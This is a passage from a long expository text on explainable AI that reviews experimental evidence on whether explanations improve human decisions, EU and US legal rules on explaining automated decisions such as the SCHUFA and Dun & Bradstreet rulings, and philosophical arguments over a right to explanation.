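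*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the newest meta-analysis of decision accuracy, covers 33 studies of classification tasks and isolates the effect of explanations. In comparisons with about 7,700 participants, adding explanations to an AI's answers improved accuracy by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were ten percentage points, the gain would be less than one point.

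Even this may be too high. The average benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not significantly different from zero. Feature attributions did slightly better (0.11) than example-based explanations (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02), but the differences could be due to chance, so the evidence doesn't support choosing one type over another to make people more accurate. It also doesn't show whether counterfactuals help a refused applicant decide what to change, which is a different task.

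### When explanations do help

Explanations can help in some settings and do harm in others even when their average effect is near zero. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) is one of the papers that report a benefit. A designer can learn more from what the cases where explanations helped have in common than from the average.

Explanations may help more when people also get feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked which of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues told participants the right answer after each case. Only ten did so in any condition. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When they had both, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its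 interval included zero. People plausibly need to see outcomes to learn which explanations go with mistakes.

These results are correlational, as Berger and colleagues stress, and none of the papers included an experiment that varied the feedback. The comparison also doesn't show that explanations caused the good results. For example, Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every case, and people with explanations beat both the model and people working alone. But people who saw only the model's confidence did just as well.

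Whether explanations reduce over-reliance may also depend on how much effort it takes to check the model. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, cites a study that used a cost-benefit framework and found situations where they do. If an explanation points to one sentence in a long contract, a lawyer can read that sentence and see whether the model is right. A bank employee can't check a loan prediction this way from a list of feature weights, because nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay.

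### Whether trust requires explanation

These experiments mostly contradict the premise that people won't trust a model without an explanation. The clinicians diagnosing melanoma gained six points when given unexplained predictions, and the people estimating apartment prices followed a black box as closely as a formula they could read. These participants had agreed to take part in a study, though, and little depended on their answers. A hospital might still refuse to buy a model it can't inspect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that people may be more willing to adopt simple models, which would be a benefit if they would otherwise use no model.

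A better version of the premise is that people need explanations to judge when to trust a model. The evidence is against this too, at least for the explanations and tasks that researchers have tested most. If people needed explanations to make that judgment, adding them should improve decisions by much more than 0.09. The experiments can't show whether an unexplained model deserves trust, which depends on how reliable it is and what counts as good evidence of that.

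These experiments also provide little evidence about using explanations to find faults in a model. Participants typically judge cases quickly and one at a time. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, a review took about 17 seconds. A developer can spend weeks on one model, compare thousands of explanations, and run a test whenever something looks suspicious. Finding a fault once can also prevent errors in every later case, which experiments on individual decisions don't measure.

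Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used transparency to predict a mistake by the model. They could see from its formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. However, showing participants the same formula made them worse at noticing the mistake.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model, built by Deasy and colleagues, that predicts deaths in intensive care from a large number of recorded variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. The prediction might be accurate at that hospital, but it would fail wherever priests visit for other reasons. Someone who knows this can remove the variable or test the model without it.

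Such cases show that people can find serious faults by examining a model, but the cases are not controlled experiments, so they don't show how often developers succeed or how many faults they miss.

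## What the law requires to be explained

Most experiments study the people who use a model, but laws that require explanations mainly protect the person whose loan or job application the model helped to reject. That person can't overrule the model, but may want to correct an error, dispute the decision or apply again. A law could require an interpretable model, an explanation of the individual decision, or only some information about the general procedure.

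### The European data protection rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automated decisions mainly in four articles. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision.

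Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organizations to tell people about automated decision-making when they obtain personal data. The organizations must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences for the person. Article 15 lets people request the same information.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a decision. That wording appears only in the preamble, where Recital 71 lists an explanation among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

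### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) started the dispute with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the GDPR would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, and that people can explain an algorithm only if they can put the trained model into words. They expected this to be a serious challenge for companies.

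Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of why it reached one decision. They also distinguished explanations that a company gives before a decision from those it gives afterwards. Before the decision, only a general description is possible, and they argued that the GDPR requires no more than that:

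- Article 22 lists the safeguards that companies must provide, and an explanation is not among them.
- Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it only in the recital.
- Articles 13 and 14 typically apply before a company has decided anything. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", so it should cover the same information.

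Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They thought a right to meaningful information about the logic involved is a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. The information has to mean something to the person who receives it, who usually isn't an expert, and be good enough for that person to use their other rights.

Selbst and Powles also doubted that general and specific explanations are separate. The loan formula supports their view, because anyone who knows the formula and the applicant's details can work out the score of −0.6 and see where it came from. A full account of that system is therefore also an account of each decision. But the distinction still mattered for neural networks, the models that people worried about most. A full account of a neural network would be too long for an applicant to use, and a short summary wouldn't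 show why the network refused that particular person.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since settled much of this in two cases about credit scores. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay. According to the CJEU (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which elements it counted and how heavily, because it considered this a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

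If that argument had succeeded, OQ couldn't have got an explanation from anyone. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have owed an explanation because it had supposedly made no decision. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, in which case SCHUFA would have to provide the information.

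The ruling applies only when the lender or other recipient of a score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The judges set no percentage, so it is unclear whether the ruling would apply if a bank approved 40% of applicants with low scores after reading their other documents.

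The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company needs one of the exceptions before it can automate such decisions.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but the score showed very good credit, so it was unlikely to be the reason for the refusal.

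An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency hadn't given CK meaningful information, but the authority in charge of enforcement decided that the agency had done enough. CK went to court again. This time the judges appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
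- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The court based the right to an explanation on Article 15 and used Recital 71 only to interpret that article, so it didn't matter that the recital isn't binding.

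The judges also compared translations of Article 15. The Dutch version refers to useful information and the Romanian version to relevant information, while the English "meaningful" can suggest that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary.

### What a company has to explain

A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The description must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of the person's data the company used. The company does not have to disclose the full algorithm. Sending it to CK would not be enough anyway, because the CJEU does not consider a complex formula or a detailed description of every step a concise and intelligible explanation.

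The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, the bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 42,000.

An interpretable model therefore helps a company comply but doesn't guarantee compliance. The four-line CORELS list is probably short and plain enough to send to someone as it stands. The bank's formula might not be, if the applicant isn't comfortable with algebra. A network's ten million weights certainly aren't, but the CJEU ruled that complexity doesn't relieve a company of its duty to explain.

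The words "actually applied" could be a problem for companies that explain black boxes with surrogate models. If a surrogate gave the wrong reasons, like the invented formula for age and group, a bank that sent them out would be describing principles its model hadn't applied. The judges did not discuss surrogates, so this is an inference, but it is the natural reading of their wording. Counterfactuals are safer because the bank can check them on the model itself.

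CK would have had trouble checking an explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be broad enough for her to verify that the decision was based on it. The CJEU confirmed that she can check her personal data, and that the agency has to explain why its "actual" profile of her, if there was one, differed from the good score it sent. It did not rule that she must be able to verify the explanation. The problem was obvious here because the good score contradicted the refusal, but a false explanation that fitted the refusal would be much harder to notice.

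### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide this in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Secrecy can limit what the person is told, but it should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

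This procedure works well when secrecy is the only obstacle. An official who sees a secret table of points can compare it with what the company told the customer. If the company hands over a large neural network, the official can't read it and would have to test it by changing the inputs.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's right to an explanation mainly covers decisions in which no human plays a meaningful part. If a bank employee really weighs a score against other evidence, the bank may owe the applicant no explanation under Article 15. The AI Act, an EU law from 2024, covers more of these cases. Its Annex III lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, including some in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The amended text, printed in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has one article on explaining decisions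 to the people affected and another on transparency towards organizations that use AI systems.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an Annex III system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organization bases the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR still governs fully automated decisions.

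Suppose an employer uses a program to rank job applicants, and a manager reads the ten highest-ranked applications and picks one. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant could learn that the program ranked her 40th and that the manager never read her application. It is less clear whether she could learn why it ranked her 40th, because Article 86 refers to the system's role and not its logic.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Of the rules in this section, this comes closest to requiring an interpretable model, but "interpret" is as ambiguous here as elsewhere. A hospital can interpret a risk score of 0.7 if it knows that about 70% of patients with that score have the disease, even if nobody knows how the network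 calculated it.

The rest of Article 13 supports this weaker reading. The instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests, what might make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it works for specific groups. Developers have to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", so a developer whose system has no such ability could argue that there is nothing to describe. Much of what Article 13 requires is evidence of reliability, which a reliabilist would want too.

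Article 14 requires human oversight. The people who supervise a system should be able to interpret its output correctly and should stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The experiment with clinicians and biased models suggests that showing an explanation isn't enough to prevent over-reliance.

### When Article 86 applies

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The requirements for Annex III systems, including Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by other EU safety laws. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gain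 time, because they leave the act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

The date for Article 86 is harder to work out, but formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. That is the act's general start date, which covers every part without a date of its own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the amendment kept this date and changed it only for high-risk systems under the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter.

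People probably can't use Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. A refused applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the system, which may be all that Article 86 requires.

The second reason is stronger. Under the amended Article 111, the act applies to high-risk systems already in use before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, every system in use before then falls under this exemption, so Article 86 applies to no system until that day. However, different parts of Chapter III have different dates, so a court might read the wording another way.

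Under the exemption, a bank that introduces a credit scoring system in November 2027 could use it for years without having to give explanations under Article 86, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A bank that introduces the same system a month later would have to give explanations from the start. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

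Enforcement of Article 86 of the AI Act may be weaker than under the GDPR, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights to information. The AI Act lists duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. As reproduced in EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*, that list doesn't include Article 86, so in most cases each country has to set its own penalty. The exception is systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, for which violating any applicable provision can lead to a fine.

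### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Instead of starting from a right not to be subject to automated decisions, Article 22 would have listed the conditions under which companies may make them. Those conditions were still a contract, a law or consent. The CJEU already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, so the rewording would have changed less than it might seem.

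A change to the contract condition would have mattered more, because an automated decision could have counted as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then have automated its refusals more easily, but Article 15 would still have entitled applicants to an explanation.

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, seems to have resisted the changes to Article 22 at first. An early Council text appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the rewrite. The Council circulated a revised text in May and announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), so the early draft is only weak evidence of what that position does with Article 22. Parliament also has to agree to any change, so the existing article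 stays in force until both institutions adopt the same text.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

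The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Both methods are simple feature attributions, and they can give different results.

In the loan example, years at address is the main reason for refusal when the borrower is compared with the average applicant. Suppose that applicants who only just pass have an average income of 32,000, two and a half years at their address and 0.4 missed payments. Compared with them, the borrower lost 0.1 points on income, 0.1 on years at address and 0.6 on missed payments, so missed payments becomes the main reason. The bank can list all three factors, but a lender that uses 30 and reports only four might give an applicant quite different reasons depending on which comparison it makes.

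The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations are approximations and lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real reason.

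The circulars are guidance, and the bureau withdrew many of its guidance documents in 2025. But the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

### Colorado and California

Regulation B covers only credit. In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law for AI systems that are a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, insurance and health care. An organization that decided against someone would have to tell them the principal reasons, how and to what degree the system contributed, and what kinds of data it used and where they came from. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the start to 30 June 2026 while they debated a rewrite, so the 2024 text shows what such a law can demand but may not match what companies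 in Colorado must do now.

California approved privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses must notify people beforehand. If a person asks, the business must also explain in plain language how the technology processed that person's information and how the business used the result, though it may withhold trade secrets. Many bank loans fall outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts information that federal financial privacy law covers.

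### Pressure towards interpretable models

The rules differ in what someone has to explain, but none of them clearly requires an interpretable model:

| Rule | Interpretable model | Account of one decision | Information about the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | No | No | Yes |
| GDPR Article 15 | No | Yes, if automated | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22 | No | No, but a right to contest it | No |
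| AI Act Article 13 | Not clearly | No | Yes, for the deployer |
| AI Act Article 86 | No | Yes, its main elements | Yes, the system's role |
| Regulation B | No | Yes, the principal reasons | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law | No | Yes | Yes, the system's part and the data |
| California's regulations | No | Yes | Yes |

Goodman and Flaxman were right that the GDPR lets people ask for an explanation of a decision, but wrong that the explanation has to describe the whole model. Rudin's proposed ban on some black boxes would go further than any of these rules.

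Some of the legal rules still indirectly favor interpretable models because they require the explanation to be accurate. A lender that uses a short list of rules can read the reasons for a decision off the list, but one that uses a neural network has to show that the reasons it reports are the ones that affected the result. Bilodeau and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on SHAP or integrated gradients alone when telling applicants what would have changed the decision.

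## Whether people are owed an explanation of decisions about them

Lawmakers can create or repeal a legal right to an explanation. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether people have a moral right to one, which the law ought to protect. Critics argue that explanations are too burdensome to provide, that other safeguards work better, or that it is inconsistent to ask more of machines than of human officials.

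### The argument from self-advocacy

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022), an influential defense of the right, starts with Josef K., the main character of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He can't show that he is innocent, and he couldn't have avoided punishment by following the rules, because he doesn't know them. Teachers in Washington, D.C., faced a milder form of the same problem after the city introduced a scoring model called IMPACT in 2009 to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

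Vredenburgh calls what these people lack "informed self-advocacy". It consists of three abilities: to influence the rules one lives under, to plan one's life around them, and to get mistaken or unfair decisions corrected. The argument for the right has five steps:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they deal with institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically avoid.
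2. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten this interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it, because other kinds of information protect it less well.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably object to.
5. A demand that meets all these conditions is a right, so people have a right to an explanation.

The argument covers employers, lenders, courts and welfare offices, but not decisions with low stakes.

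A skeptic might think people need only evidence of unfair treatment, not an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, though he had received no complaints about his behavior at work since the diagnosis. His father, a retired lawyer, used the test result to file a discrimination complaint.

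Evidence was enough for Behm, whose father was a lawyer, but Vredenburgh points out that most people don't have that advantage. They wouldn't see what was objectionable from the word "red" alone. If the employer had to say why it considered the test relevant to the job, they would have a claim to dispute.

Vredenburgh has in mind two kinds of explanation, neither of which describes how a model computed its answer. One states the rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people criticize the rule or show that somebody misapplied it. The other describes what generally causes the outcomes that the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers repay, which helps people plan.

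Knowing the general rules a system follows can be enough for people to correct mistakes in their own cases. An Australian government algorithm looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits. Once public campaigns had explained the method, people could challenge the resulting debts without a detailed explanation of their own case.

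### Whether the cost is tolerable

Vredenburgh acknowledges that a short explanation may omit what matters, while a detailed one may be too hard to use. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve this but would be very expensive for the institution. As a compromise, Vredenburgh proposes explaining only the general rules and giving people free access to experts who can help them apply the rules to their own case.

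Welfare caseworkers already explain decisions to applicants. When Indiana automated welfare decisions, some people got denial notices that said "failure to cooperate". Before that, they could have phoned a caseworker to learn which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice a pattern that no single applicant could.

The compromise works best when an institution has rules it can state. For a neural network, Vredenburgh relies on simplified versions of the algorithm, but also says that false explanations are useless or harmful. A simplified version can match all of the network's outputs and still misrepresent how the network reached them. Vredenburgh's right rules out an opaque procedure if no adequate explanation is available and the decision imposes a serious harm or denies an entitlement. That comes close to Rudin's ban on some black boxes, though Vredenburgh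 allows more abstract explanations when an institution hands out benefits such as jobs.

Causal explanations avoid the problem with surrogates because they describe borrowers, not the model. But they can mislead applicants about what would raise their scores. Paying off a debt may make an applicant more likely to repay the next loan, but the score won't change if the bank's formula has no term for debt. This is a good reason to include the decision rules as well, as Vredenburgh does.

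### Which premises the critics reject

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, mainly attacks the premise that the cost is tolerable. Taylor accepts that explanations would be good to have, since they could help people judge whether decisions are fair, pursue their own goals and notice wider social harm. But a right has to justify its burden, and Taylor sees three difficulties:

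- With complex models, it may be impossible to find out which factors made the difference.
- People sometimes need to know why a factor counted. A bank might cite a short loan history because long histories indicate responsible borrowing, or only because they go with wealth, which seems less fair. Taylor doubts that it even makes sense to ask a machine for its reasons.
- Banks, schools and police forces would have to be far more open than anyone expected them to be when people made the decisions.

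Taylor would judge automated systems by their outcomes rather than by the reasons for their decisions. If a system consistently favors the rich, that is enough to object to it.

The objection about reasons barely affects Vredenburgh's version of the right, which requires reasons from the bank rather than the machine. Complex models are hard to explain, but anyone who can run one can at least test whether changing one input changes the answer. The objection that openness is a burden is harder to dismiss. Vredenburgh replies that credit and employment law already require institutions to give reasons, so the burden can't be intolerable in general. That is a fair reply, though much of the evidence for it comes from institutions that use human-written rules.

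Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, mainly deny that explanations are necessary. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to an explanation of a whole system of automated decisions, and a right based on public reason, the idea that people with power must justify it in terms that citizens can accept. They argue that each version is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

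Mistakes that only an explanation would reveal may be rare, but that doesn't settle whether people are owed one. Most convictions are correct, yet legal systems let defendants appeal because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. If one in 1,000 automated decisions contains such a mistake, a system that makes a million decisions a year will wrong 1,000 people. Whether that justifies a right to explanation depends on how much of a burden it is to offer explanations to everyone else, so the dispute returns to Vredenburgh's premise about that burden.

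Grote and Paulo (2025) also question whether explanations protect people, but for a different reason. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by Grote and Huang, they argue that interpreting an algorithmic explanation takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which one can't assume laypeople have. They favor something like the system for medicines, in which independent institutions establish that a product is safe.

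Vredenburgh's free experts would help with this problem, but at extra cost. A safety regulator can assure teachers that a scoring model is accurate on average, but a fired teacher still wouldn't know whether her own score was a mistake.

### Human deciders are opaque too

A loan officer may refuse an applicant on a hunch and think of a reason afterwards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems. They worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human deciders can be. Society lets people make important decisions despite this opacity, so on this argument, opacity is no reason to reject an algorithm that is no more opaque than a person.

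Psychological research supports the claim that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. *The Psychologist* reports that a team of researchers called this self-delusion and concluded that demanding more transparency from algorithms that are more accurate than people might harm social welfare. The magazine rightly adds that this conclusion depends on the algorithms actually being more accurate.

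The double-standard argument requires only that people and machines be held to the same standard, so demanding more from people would also satisfy it. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation applies to decisions made by people too, because an office with secret rules leaves its clients as helpless as a secret algorithm would. The argument therefore counts against laws that single out machines, but not against Vredenburgh's position.

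In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, specifying two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. Differences between people and machines in scale, uniformity and accountability might justify a double standard.

If 1,000 loan officers each decide 1,000 applications a year and get 1% of them wrong, each makes ten mistakes, for a total of 10,000. A model with the same error rate would also make 10,000 mistakes if it decided all million applications. The officers' mistakes have many causes, but most of the model's may have one, so examining the model can prevent many more mistakes than examining one officer. This is a strong argument for testing models more thoroughly than people, but not for explaining each decision to the person concerned.

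**Uniformity.** Suppose five employers each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject her about once in 3,000 times. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in five. She has a much stronger need to know what went wrong in that case, because applying elsewhere won't help. Of the three differences, this one best supports a stricter standard for explanations to individuals, though the same argument applies to a rule that human staff follow at every employer.

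Uniformity also makes a stricter standard easier to meet. A model can be more transparent than a person in one respect, because a tester can submit the same application to it twice with one detail changed, whereas a loan officer might remember the first version.

Explanations help people hold decision-makers accountable. An official who gives a reason for a decision can face questions about it and has to apply it consistently to the next case, even if the reason came after the decision. A model can't take responsibility in this way, but the organization that uses it can. A contribution to Verfassungsblog proposes that public agencies explain AI-supported decisions by the existing standard for human ones. The agency then remains fully responsible, and people can question it in ordinary language. Accountability is therefore a reason to hold organizations to the same standard whether they use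 people or machines, rather than to a stricter one when they use machines.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, regard giving adequate reasons as part of respecting people's agency. They fear that if government agencies use inscrutable algorithms, the part of public life that humans can explain will gradually shrink. The comparison with individual officials doesn't answer this worry, because human hunches have always existed alongside written reasons.

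### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also thinks it is a mistake to require explanations from AI just because it is AI. Whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what makes it. Many uses of AI are harmless enough that they don't need an explanation.

For decisions that do need an explanation, Robbins argues that requiring one would make machine learning either impossible to check or redundant. People can use an explanation to judge a decision only if they know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know that, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

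The dilemma is persuasive for decisions with settled criteria. If a benefit goes to everyone over 65 with an income below a fixed limit, deciding who gets it doesn't require learning anything from data. But a bank can know that income, years at an address and missed payments are acceptable factors without knowing how much each should count. Machine learning can find the weights, and an explanation can confirm that the model uses no other factors.

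People can also recognize an unacceptable consideration, such as the red sports car in organ allocation, without a complete list of acceptable ones. Robbins's argument still challenges developers who use a black box for such decisions, because they often need only the weights of the considerations, which a readable model can supply.

### Counterfactuals that leave the black box closed

Many participants in the early debate assumed that explaining a decision meant explaining how the system worked. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) rejected this assumption in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They proposed that companies give people counterfactual explanations instead. For example, a bank could tell a rejected loan applicant that an income of 42,000 would have been enough.

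They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future. The approach also suits companies because it works on any model, takes little computation and reveals much less about a trade secret than the formula would. Laypeople can follow it easily. Huang and Grote cite psychological research finding that children start, between the ages of five and twelve, to reason about what might have happened.

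This answers part of Taylor's objection, because a company can identify a factor that made a difference without understanding the rest of the model. But identifying the factor doesn't show why it counted or whether it should have. A more serious problem is that each decision has many true counterfactuals, and the one that helps a person plan is usually not the one that helps them contest the decision.

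### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote separate three purposes that people often run together when they ask for an explanation:

- **Justification** is about whether an organization should use the model at all. It concerns everyone the model might affect, and it includes reliability and fairness. Experts have to establish these, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so.
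- **Recourse** is about getting a better decision next time. The person takes it for granted that the decision was acceptable and that the advice is honest.
- **Contestability** is about getting a past decision revoked or at least reviewed. The person suspects an error, and the organization may prefer not to reveal it.

This use of "justification" is broader than that of Babic and colleagues, who wanted people to give acceptable reasons for sensitive decisions even when nobody understands the model.

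Huang and Grote consider a decision contestable if the person has enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. The information doesn't have to prove a mistake, although overturning the decision may take more evidence. They say "information" rather than "explanation" because a model's uncertainty about a case could be grounds for a review even though it doesn't explain the decision.

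In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a company rejects a job applicant, Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the year of experience. That is true and useful for his career, but it hides the discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be entitled to use the counterfactual about race, even if race wasn't the main reason for the rejection.

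Giving advice and supporting a complaint require different counterfactuals because they involve different kinds of feature. Advice is useful only if it concerns something the person can change, but the features a decision-maker may not use, such as race, sex and age, are mostly ones people can't easily change. A law that requires one counterfactual per decision will therefore serve at most one of these purposes, and an organization that can choose which to report has an incentive to avoid any that would support a complaint. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

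### Which errors a counterfactual exposes

When a model discriminates by a feature it uses, an explanation such as "If you were white, you would have got an interview" can be enough to demand a review. Even if a better test result would have got Behm the job, he would still have had to show that his illness lowered the result and had little to do with the work.

Checking for this kind of discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A woman who isn't white might learn that neither being white nor being a man would alone have got her the interview. A white man with her qualifications might still have got it. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three changes to test, and ten give 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023.

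Counterfactuals can miss discrimination through a proxy. In the earlier audit, the gap in approval rates between groups A and B apparently came from years at address. The bank's formula has no term for group, so changing only an applicant's group would never change the result. Counterfactuals about group would therefore show no discrimination, even though the gap in approval rates needs investigating.

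Suppose a hospital's model is 95% accurate and predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the model wouldn't have predicted a high risk if he weren't vegan. This pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. He can argue that the pattern doesn't fit him and that he is probably among the 5% of cases the model gets wrong.

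The counterfactual lets him make his argument only because he knows about iron, anemia and his own condition. A counterfactual about how much he sleeps could be just as true but would not have helped him.

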